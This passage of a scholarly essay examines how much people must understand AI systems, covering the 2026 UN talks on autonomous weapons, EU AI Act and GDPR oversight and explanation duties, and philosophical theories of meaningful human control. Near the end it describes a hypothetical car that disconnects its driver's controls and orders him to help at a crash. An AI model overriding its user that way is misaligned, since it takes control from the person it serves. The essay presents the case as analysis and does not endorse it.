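None of the eight opposed "reliable". It also requires the least of people, because engineers can establish on a test range that a weapon performs consistently without any commander learning how it behaves. "Explainable", which comes closest to requiring an understanding of reasons, was among the most contested. India's delegate said it was unclear what explainability and traceability would mean for weapon design, and that neither is a term of the law of war. Both points are fair, but a treaty about a new kind of weapon would almost certainly need some new terms. Ireland noted that the CCW's amended protocol on mines already sets engineering requirements that the general law does not contain.

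Utrecht University and APILS proposed a way to keep the substance of the four disputed words even if the Group failed to agree on the words themselves. They thought most of that substance was already elsewhere in the draft. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate covered predictability, the paragraphs on testing and on biased data covered much of reliability, and the paragraphs on understanding a weapon's capabilities and limitations covered explainability. Traceability was the least well represented, so they suggested adding a one-sentence instruction for states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a weapon had functioned.

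The suggestion works better for predictability than for explainability. If people can anticipate a weapon's effects, the weapon is predictable in the sense that matters most to a commander. But people can understand what a weapon can and cannot do without being able to explain why it attacked one lorry and not the next. Treating a paragraph on capabilities and limitations as a requirement of explainability therefore reduces explainability to functional understanding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots may have found that acceptable, since its delegate told the same meeting that users need "an adequate functional understanding" to exercise meaningful human control.

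### What the Group adopted

On the morning of 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he kept the four words but clarified what each required. He also changed the paragraph's opening so that states would only have to ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects, not that they do. His reason was that nobody can easily guarantee understanding. The United States had proposed the same change the day before.

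The new wording describes the weapon rather than the people who use it, as the earlier wording did. A drone with an excellent manual can be understood even if its crew never opened the manual, so states would have to use training to ensure that the crew does understand it. The drafts recommended such training separately. The chair's reason still has some merit, because a government can test whether a display confuses trained operators but cannot promise that a particular lieutenant will understand everything at a given moment.

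The Group adopted its report by consensus late on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed, and that campaign groups were already criticising leading countries for moving too slowly. The following week, the chair described the outcome to the committee preparing the treaty's next Review Conference, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The adopted measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", which keeps the weaker form of the verb. The chair's summary mentioned none of the four disputed words.

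The adopted text also requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law. The word order is probably deliberate. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The December draft had said "human judgement and control", which can easily be read as human control. In the adopted phrase, "human" comes only before "judgment", so the Group endorsed both control and human judgment without quite using the term "human control". A side event at the session, listed by UNODA, had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

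A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye explained how it interpreted the near-final text, and the United Nations transcript shows that one paragraph still dealt with changes to mission parameters. Türkiye understood this paragraph to allow a weapon to protect itself and navigate within limits that a person had authorised. Türkiye also listed paragraph 32 among the mandatory provisions. In the drafts, that paragraph contained the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, so some form of the ban probably remained too.

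Türkiye added that control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not mean constant, direct human control. It also stated that the report does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. An army that buys a weapon abroad could therefore follow the agreed elements without the means to gain a mechanistic understanding of the weapon.

The chair removed from the drafts a paragraph against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, because some states would not accept "shall" and others feared that a softer verb would weaken existing duties. Austria complained to the preparatory committee that the text had lost important paragraphs in the final week, and that a few delegations had made some fundamental changes at the last minute.

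The definition also changed, which affects what users have to understand. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report covers any set of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with lethal results while no human operator intervenes. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The chair thought the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this because the components of a modern network can combine much more loosely. One sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest launcher may fire. An hour later, different components may fill these roles. Sari concludes that people cannot always determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon.

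This could be a serious difficulty for a commander, because testing and training teach people about a particular system in particular conditions. If the system is whatever components are connected at the time, the commander may know each one well and still not know how the combination will behave. The requirement that people can understand the system's effects would then apply to a combination that nobody had tested as a whole.

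### Predictability as a legal standard

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets a higher standard than the Group did. It holds that people must be able to sufficiently understand, predict and explain an autonomous weapon's effects. Because this standard concerns effects, it does not obviously require anyone to know how the weapon's software works. But explaining an effect takes more than foreseeing it. A commander might know from long experience that a weapon avoids ambulances, yet be unable to explain what went wrong if it hits one.

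In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August before the last session, the ICRC defended the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit. It argued that the ban and the four disputed words together implement the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also considered testing in realistic and variable environments essential for meaningful human control.

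The ICRC also wanted to restrict the targets. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it thought that in almost any realistic fighting they would create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for instance on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It would allow autonomous weapons to target objects only if these were military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a civilian bus again by the time the weapon finds it, whereas a tank is unlikely to stop being a military objective in the meantime. If the permitted targets hardly change, the commander can foresee the weapon's effects with less understanding of how it reacts to changing circumstances.

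The Group repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on it, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The legal scholar Rain Liivoja examines whether predictability can serve as a standard. The term was first used in the talks as a technical description and gradually became a proposed rule. National policies on military AI largely avoid it.

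Liivoja finds two considerations in favour of such a rule. It has a basis in the existing law of war, and engineers can assess predictability by technical means. Liivoja also identifies four difficulties. Predictability is an open-ended concept, and it is hard to set criteria for it in advance. Armed forces benefit from being unpredictable to their enemies, and predictability is hard to separate from reliability, traceability and explainability.

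The point about enemies looks the easiest to answer, at least partly, because a commander can know how a weapon will behave when others don't. But an enemy who captures a few of the weapons and runs the same tests may learn the same regularities. If a designer adds randomness to prevent this, the commander's predictions also get worse.

The open-endedness of "adequately" seems a bigger obstacle. Liivoja distinguishes technical from operational predictability, much as UNIDIR earlier distinguished predicting what a weapon does from predicting what results. A drone might carry out its programmed search correctly in 999 flights out of 1,000 and still have effects that nobody expected, because a column of refugees had entered the area. Whoever applies the rule must decide which kind of predictability it covers and what failure rate is tolerable, and the answer for a minefield at sea may not suit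 a city.

Liivoja concludes that a future agreement should state what predictability requires rather than use the word without defining it. Utrecht University and APILS had given the Group much the same advice. A clause limiting a weapon to one hour and one valley, for example, may better help a commander foresee what the weapon will do than a clause calling it predictable. Stating the requirements would also answer Russia's complaint about undefined terms, but not China's complaint about intrusion, because detailed requirements are more intrusive than vague ones.

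### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the treaty's members endorse the agreed elements at the Seventh Review Conference and decide there by consensus how the Group's work would continue. Governments wanted very different outcomes on the future work. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the treaty, that were ready to negotiate from the Group's text. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding agreement in 2027. Austria told the preparatory committee that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve anything the last week had left open.

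Russia told the same committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepted that human control is important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Taken literally, this would let each state decide how much its commanders had to understand. The United Kingdom and China both wanted a new mandate that all members could agree on, but did not say that it should lead to a treaty.

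The decision required consensus, so both Austria and Russia had to be able to accept any new mandate. One conceivable compromise was a mandate to draft an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. This would produce a text rather than just more discussion, but it would postpone the decision that divided the two countries. It might also make the argument about understanding harder to settle. Governments that could tolerate "can be understood" in a list of non-binding elements would probably want to know who has to be able to understand the weapon, and how anyone would check, before they accepted the phrase in a possible treaty.

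## What do laws on civilian AI require an overseer to understand?

The weapons talks were about what commanders and operators must know, and armies don't have to explain themselves to the people they attack. Civilian law also has to deal with the people affected by a decision. When a bank uses AI to refuse a loan, EU law covers both what the employee who oversees the system must understand and what the bank must tell the applicant. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals mainly with the employee. Data protection law deals mainly with the applicant and requires a different kind of understanding.

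### The overseer under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The fourth paragraph lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseers normally work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

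Under point (a), overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. This wording closely matches functional understanding, with some foreseeability added, because noticing unexpected performance requires knowing what to expect. The Commission's stricter 2021 proposal, as quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), would have required overseers to "fully understand" the capacities and limitations. At the technical level, that paper took even this to mean that engineers could accurately describe what the system can and cannot do. The change to "properly" and "relevant" seems sensible, because probably nobody fully knows the limits of a large neural network, and someone who reviews car loans doesn't need to know how the model performs on mortgages.

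Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is knowledge about the overseer rather than the system, so it falls outside the four grades of understanding. However, overseers who know where a system tends to fail also know when to distrust it.

Point (c) is the hardest to classify. Overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. On a narrow reading, they need only functional understanding: they have to know what an output means, for instance that a score is a probability, not a verdict. On a wider reading, they have to know why this particular person got this score, which is understanding of reasons. The mention of tools favours the wider reading, since many such tools show which inputs affected a result most. But the word "available" suggests that the law does not require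 an overseer to understand the reasons without them.

Under point (d), overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. Under point (e), they must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Pressing the button may take little understanding, provided that the designers worked out in advance what a safe state is. Overriding an output takes more, because a reviewer who knows that a model is wrong in one case in twenty still doesn't know which decisions to reverse.

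None of the five points requires mechanistic understanding. When software identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image, the Act also bars the deployer from acting on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can do this by comparing faces, without knowing how the software works. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

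Providers can only make it possible for overseers to understand a system. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore goes further than the weapons text that states adopted in September 2026, which requires only that people can understand a system.

### When the duties apply

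These duties do not apply yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex. These include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the article will apply from 2 August 2028.

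Systems already in use have more time to comply with the high-risk rules, and some may never have to. For example, the rules may never apply to a credit model that a bank puts into service in November 2027 if its design never changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

In the meantime, providers and deployers have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Since the amendment, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

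### What the affected person must be told

Data protection law already applies, and an Austrian case shows how much it requires. A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her not creditworthy. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. It replied that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what she was entitled to know, and the CJEU answered in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

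The case depended on two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

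An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the customer needed, among other things, the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should give her a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

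The CJEU instead read her right as requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly enough for her to see which of her data it had used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm or give a complex account of it, but it could not use complexity as an excuse for explaining nothing. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much different data about the customer would have changed the result.

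The company may also be allowed to withhold trade secrets from the customer, but it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that member states may not decide the matter in advance this way.

In the terms used so far, the customer was entitled to an understanding of reasons. The CJEU argued that people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. Telling her how different data would have changed the result, which Critch and Krueger call explainability, requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is a safeguard against the fluent but false explanations that Critch and Krueger warned about. Dun & Bradstreet had described equal weighting and very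 good credit, while the real profile had led to a refusal. The CJEU held that if the two results did differ, the company had to explain the difference.

### When a human's involvement counts

The right the CJEU interpreted applies to people subject to solely automated decisions, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

An earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), limits this tactic when one company calculates a score and another uses it. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, the score itself counts as an automated decision if the second company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Having an employee sign whatever the score implies does not change that.

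LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report written with the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be more than a formality, and that the reviewer must be competent and act in good time. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) gives an invented example of oversight that fails this test. A clerk in a housing office oversees a tool that ranks applicants and gives a one-line reason for each. She may move anyone up or down, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. She also cannot see what the ranking left out or how the tool produced the reasons, so she has little basis for deciding whom to move.

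The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider the use of profiling, as Keystone Law's *Digital explainer what did the UK mean by smart data use* points out. The definition does not mention understanding. A minister may specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement, so the government could raise or lower the standard.

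Less now depends on passing the test, because the law changed on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework based on safeguards. The legal charity Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that the change removed the right to meaningful human involvement in significant decisions, except those that use especially sensitive data. A British lender may now fully automate many refusals if it informs applicants and lets them make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. A human then gets involved only after a complaint, but still has to understand enough to answer it.

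Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was not satisfied with the wider law, and its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee also complained that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. A reviewer at such an organisation may be answerable for limitations that only the developer knows about.

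### A refused loan

Suppose a bank in the EU refuses a loan because its model estimates the applicant's risk of default at 9%, above the bank's 6% limit. The model is new enough for Article 14 to apply, and an employee reviews refusals before the bank sends them.

The reviewer must know what the 9% refers to, for instance missing three payments in a row within a year. They must also know where the model is weak. For example, it might overestimate the risk for recent immigrants with no local credit record. They need to recognise their own tendency to agree with a precise-looking number, and have the authority and time to grant the loan anyway. They don't need to know how the model combines its inputs.

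If the decision counts as solely automated, the bank must tell the applicant which of her data it used and how, in terms she can follow. It might be enough to tell her that the model used her income, her address history and two missed phone bills, and that without the missed bills the estimate would have been 5%. If an outside agency calculated the score and the bank drew strongly on it, the agency must also give her an explanation.

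If the reviewer really did weigh up the case, Article 22 may not apply, but Article 86 of the AI Act could. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, which would include decisions a human makes with the system's help. Under the wording in activemind.legal's *Article 86*, the applicant may ask the bank for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A scholar writing for AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption questioned how much this adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but thought it could still be useful. The clearest addition seems to be its coverage of decisions with real human involvement. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

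Article 86 is in a chapter of the Act that the amendment did not postpone, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027. Until then, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR.

The applicant might reply that one of the missed bills was the phone company's mistake. A reviewer with only functional understanding knows that the model is usually right about people with credit records, but that doesn't help answer her. The reviewer has to find out whether that bill changed the decision, which requires understanding the model's reasons. So in practice, the duty to explain the decision to the applicant means that someone at the bank must be able to gain an understanding of reasons, even if Article 14 alone would not require it.

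### Is functional understanding enough for Article 14?

Lawyers and other specialists differ in what they expect of an overseer more than they openly disagree. The practitioners in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), want overseers to have enough AI literacy, training and authority to understand when something might be wrong.

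*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats proper understanding and awareness of automation bias as parts of a broader requirement that oversight be effective. Under this approach, a bank could train its reviewers well in the model's limitations and still break the law if their oversight did not work. The paper notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. DG Humana takes no position on legislation, but its view of oversight is more demanding than the practitioners', holding that an overseer who cannot interpret what a system is doing oversees it in name only.

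The wording favours the functional view for point (a), and the change from "fully" to "properly" strengthens the case for it. Points (c) and (d) are harder to satisfy on that view when a system makes recommendations about individual people. An engineer who oversees the AI in a water plant can check its output against a pressure gauge without knowing the reasons behind it. A loan reviewer can't make such a check, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Some grasp of the reasons may be the only way to tell a good refusal from a bad one. Courts will not have to settle this question before December 2027.

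Article 14 allows for such differences, since oversight must be in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Two of the European Commission's advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement in November 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They similarly recommended stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They also wanted Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, which would mean that people other than the overseer had some of the necessary knowledge.

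The recommendation does not specify how much an overseer must understand, but whether an action can be reversed affects when the overseer needs that understanding. A bank that learns from a complaint why its model wrongly refused a loan can still grant it the following week. If a system's action cannot be undone, a later explanation can help only with future cases.

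## What do the tracking and tracing conditions require?

Diplomats and legislators have mostly listed what people should know about a system. These lists don't explain why a commander or a loan reviewer needs that particular knowledge. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain why. They thought policymakers and engineers had the principle of meaningful human control but no detailed theory of what it meant. They based a theory on work about free will, in which philosophers have long asked what kind of control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them.

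### Guidance control

Compatibilists hold that a person can be responsible for a decision that has ordinary causes, such as upbringing and brain chemistry, provided it came about in the right way. Some other philosophers believe that people can be responsible only for decisions without such causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism partly because it could allow people to remain responsible for decisions they hand to machines. If responsibility depended on a special power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might automatically remove it.

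The tracking and tracing conditions are modeled on guidance control, a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

A process responds to reasons if, in a fairly broad range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and lead the person to act on it. Suppose somebody collapses in the street while an agoraphobic neighbour watches from a window. The neighbour knows they ought to help, but the phobia keeps them indoors and would do so in most similar emergencies, so the process behind their inaction doesn't respond to reasons in this sense. Asking what would have happened in other circumstances is only a way to find out how the actual process works. The theory doesn't require people to be able to bring those circumstances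 about.

A process is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects, and they must have proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who acts after brainwashing fails this test, however intelligently they respond to reasons. A person who tosses a coin to settle an important matter passes because they chose to rely on a random process, and so they are still responsible for the result.

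Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of a single person's mind, but some philosophers of mind argue that human thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If a commander acts through a drone, the drone, its displays and its crew can count as part of the process that leads to the commander's action. One can then ask whether this arrangement responds to reasons and whether somebody owns it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned responsiveness into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

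Responsiveness seems easier than ownership to extend from a person's own mind to a weapon. People live with their own minds for years before anyone holds them fully responsible, whereas an officer may have to use a weapon a week after first seeing it. The theory therefore requires understanding in place of that long familiarity.

### Tracking

The tracking condition requires that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies no matter how many layers of software or machinery lie between a person and the final effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, since a drone that cannot tell whether children are present cannot act on a reason to spare them.

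Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make "responsive" precise. In their example, a tennis fan goes to make coffee when Roger Federer is about to beat Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won. The fan comes back, sees a match point, switches off and concludes that Federer is champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true and has good grounds, but under Nozick's theory it isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

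A system that informs a commander has to pass the same test. Let P be the claim that children are present at the target.

- If P were true, the system would report P.
- If P were false, the system would not report P.

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to depend on the moral reasons of the relevant people. If they had a moral reason to call off an attack, the system would call it off, and if they had no such reason, it would not. A single correct action is weak evidence of tracking, because it may be a coincidence. Tracking doesn't require perfect reliability, so probabilistic systems can qualify, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

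A system can give correct answers without tracking the right thing. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but it was responding to the snow in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking is a relation between reasons, facts and behaviour that can hold without anyone understanding the system. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but not with the humidity. The mercury does this whether or not anyone understands why.

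The words "demonstrably and verifiably" mean that somebody has to show that the system responds to the right things. Nobody had done this for the classifier while it was sorting its photographs correctly. A tester could look inside the program or give it a photograph of a husky in the snow. The photograph test requires no knowledge of the program's mechanism, but the tester has to know enough about how classifiers fail to come up with the idea of using snow. This is a task for whoever certifies the system, and the tracking condition doesn't assign it to the commander.

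Engineers can also make tracking easier by changing the surroundings. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city can build separate lanes so that the car never meets any. This works much like the limits on area and duration in the weapons talks.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to systems of many people and machines.

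One of their examples is an airliner with a collision avoidance system that can swerve the plane in a split second. Pilots normally defer to it but can override it. Before flying, a pilot must check, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow any action the pilot may need to take. If the pilot neglects this check and then cannot avoid a collision, responsibility may trace back to that omission. If the pilot did everything properly and the design was faulty, responsibility may trace back to the designers. The designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

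The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to meet two requirements:

- They understand, or are "in the position to understand", the system's capabilities and the possible effects of using it.
- They understand, or are in the position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of how the system affects the world and because of their own role.

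This condition contains the theory's only explicit demand for human understanding, and as written the demand is modest. Only one person has to meet it, and that person may be a designer who never sees the system in use. They don't have to understand the system yet, as long as they are in a position to do so. This resembles the requirement in the 2026 weapons text that a system's effects "can be understood", except that it concerns a particular person's situation. The allowance probably also prevents a general from escaping responsibility by refusing to read the manual.

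Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition more strictly to armies. Roorda argued in 2016 that NATO's procedures for selecting targets could keep autonomous weapons under sufficient control even if nobody made a decision close to the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that commanders understand a weapon just because official procedures require them to.

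Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia, to show how much is involved. Saxon says a general must consider, among other things, an autonomous drone's accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law of war in that particular place, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. The general must also consider the operators' training and whether an enemy could tamper with the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that somebody must make sure commanders have a sound understanding of a weapon's functions, capabilities and limitations. Commanders must also feel responsible for what the weapon does, and a legal duty alone may not ensure this, because relying on computers can weaken that feeling.

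### How deep does the understanding have to go?

Knowing a system's capabilities is functional understanding, and knowing its possible effects is close to foreseeability. Neither requirement includes knowing why the system produced a particular output or how its internal workings did so. Saxon's list is similar. Its question about tampering comes closest to requiring knowledge of the mechanism, but a general doesn't need to know how the code works to learn from a security team that an enemy could take over the drone.

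Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduce the tracing condition by recalling that ownership requires a person to "properly understand and endorse the mechanism" behind their action. If a machine is part of that mechanism, the condition might seem to require mechanistic understanding of the machine. They later summarise the condition as requiring "technical" as well as moral understanding, but technical understanding could mean anything from reading a manual to reading code.

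The less demanding interpretation seems right, because the stated requirement is that the person grasp the system's capabilities and effects. It also fits guidance control better. People own their decisions without knowing how their neurons produced them. Similarly, someone who tosses a coin needs a functional understanding of it, which means knowing that the result will be random, but doesn't need to know the physics.

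Later writers have interpreted the word "understand" differently. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) asks whether understanding a system requires expert knowledge of its inner logic or only knowledge of how it typically behaves. According to Kozlovski, the framework is intentionally vague so that designers can adapt it to different settings. Kozlovski also quotes Santoni de Sio's 2024 statement that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with responsibility gaps, which are cases where a system does harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

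Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hint at a slightly higher requirement. In their thermometer example, a person who has never heard that mercury expands lacks a proper understanding of the instrument. This fact about the mechanism is very basic, but many people read thermometers without knowing it. Liu and Xu treat the theory's two conditions as the foundation of meaningful human control, but their stricter requirement, that humans understand how a system decides, does not come from those conditions.

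### When nobody has both kinds of understanding

Tracing can fail even if each relevant fact is known to someone. Suppose an army buys a drone that hunts for missile launchers. Its designer knows from tests that it often mistakes long farm trailers for launchers. She assumes that officers will decide where it is safe to use, so she doesn't regard its attacks as her responsibility. The officer who deploys the drone accepts full responsibility for what it does, but a short training course has left him believing that it can recognise launchers anywhere. He sends it over farmland at harvest time, and it kills a farmer.

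Between them, the designer and the officer knew everything they needed to prevent the death. The designer understood the drone's limits but didn't realize that she was partly responsible for its attacks. The officer knew he was responsible for them but didn't understand the drone's limits. Neither met both requirements, so the drone was not under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case with this structure and find a responsibility gap in it.

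The designer may be to blame for not warning anybody, but the condition is also meant to prevent harm, so it requires someone who is both able and motivated to step in beforehand. The designer had no motive to do so, and the officer didn't know there was any need.

If the manual had warned of the weakness, and the officer had received it and had time to read it, he would have been in a position to understand the weakness. The drone might then satisfy the tracing condition even if he never opened the manual and the farmer still died. The permissive wording therefore seems better at ensuring that someone can be blamed than at preventing harm, which may be why the two philosophers insist on training when they discuss real commanders.

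Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe the same split in driving. A carmaker knows the limits of both its software and human attention, but uses its terms and conditions to make drivers responsible for accidents. The driver knows that she is responsible, but overestimates the car and her own ability to take over in time. They say that the same person or group of persons should have both kinds of understanding, whereas the original condition required a single individual. A team might qualify if its members shared what they knew and jointly accepted responsibility, but the drone's designer and the officer, who may never have met, would not qualify.

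### Near and distant reasons

The 2018 account didn't offer a way to sort the many reasons a system might track. A car may turn right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, but the driver may also want to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. Simple intentions, such as to brake, are at the near end, plans are further away, and a society's norms and values are the most distant. Only the order of the reasons matters, so when someone on Earth steers a vehicle away from a crater on Mars, the intention to steer is still a near reason, even though the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later.

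Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving on "Autopilot", an assistance feature that required the driver to stay alert. Its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to near reasons, since it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. It responded badly to the driver's more distant intention of arriving safely, because it didn't detect the lorry and wasn't designed to pull over when the driver failed to react to its warnings. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, provided it makes the system respond better to the relevant reasons.

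To illustrate, they propose two rules for a car. The car should act on a near reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one. Among the reasons that pass this test, it should act on the nearest.

In the paper's first story, Lucy is driving home in thick fog when her car swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In the second story, John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive past without helping. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because it puts a legal duty to rescue people ahead of his plans. The paper does not recommend this policy, and mentions that other designs could give drivers more freedom.

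John's car could satisfy the tracking condition even though John can no longer direct it. It would be under the control of the society whose rule it follows. This kind of control is quite different from John's ability to intervene.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the tracking condition to the whole system, including people, roads and laws. This is their reply to the objection that no car understands human reasons well enough to compare them. Designers can do much of the thinking in advance. Lucy's car, for example, only had to detect an obstacle, because its designers had already assumed that drivers don't want to hit one.

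### Good reasons and actual motives

In this account of the scale, intentions, plans and norms all count as reasons. Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks this blurs an important distinction between motivating reasons, which are mental states that lead someone to act, and normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they expect rain has a motivating reason, but if it isn't going to rain, they have no normative reason to take it.

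Veluwenkamp argues from guidance control, a theory of personal responsibility, that systems must track normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, such as the desire for a high and the belief that the drug will provide it, but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responsiveness means responding to good reasons in that theory, it should mean the same in a theory derived from it. A car should then respond to the good reasons the driver has, even when the driver reasons badly about them.

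Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to go to a casino, where the addict will bet their child's college fund. The addict has no good reason to go, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Designers could prevent a refusal by making the car respond to reasons about the traffic but not to those about the destination.

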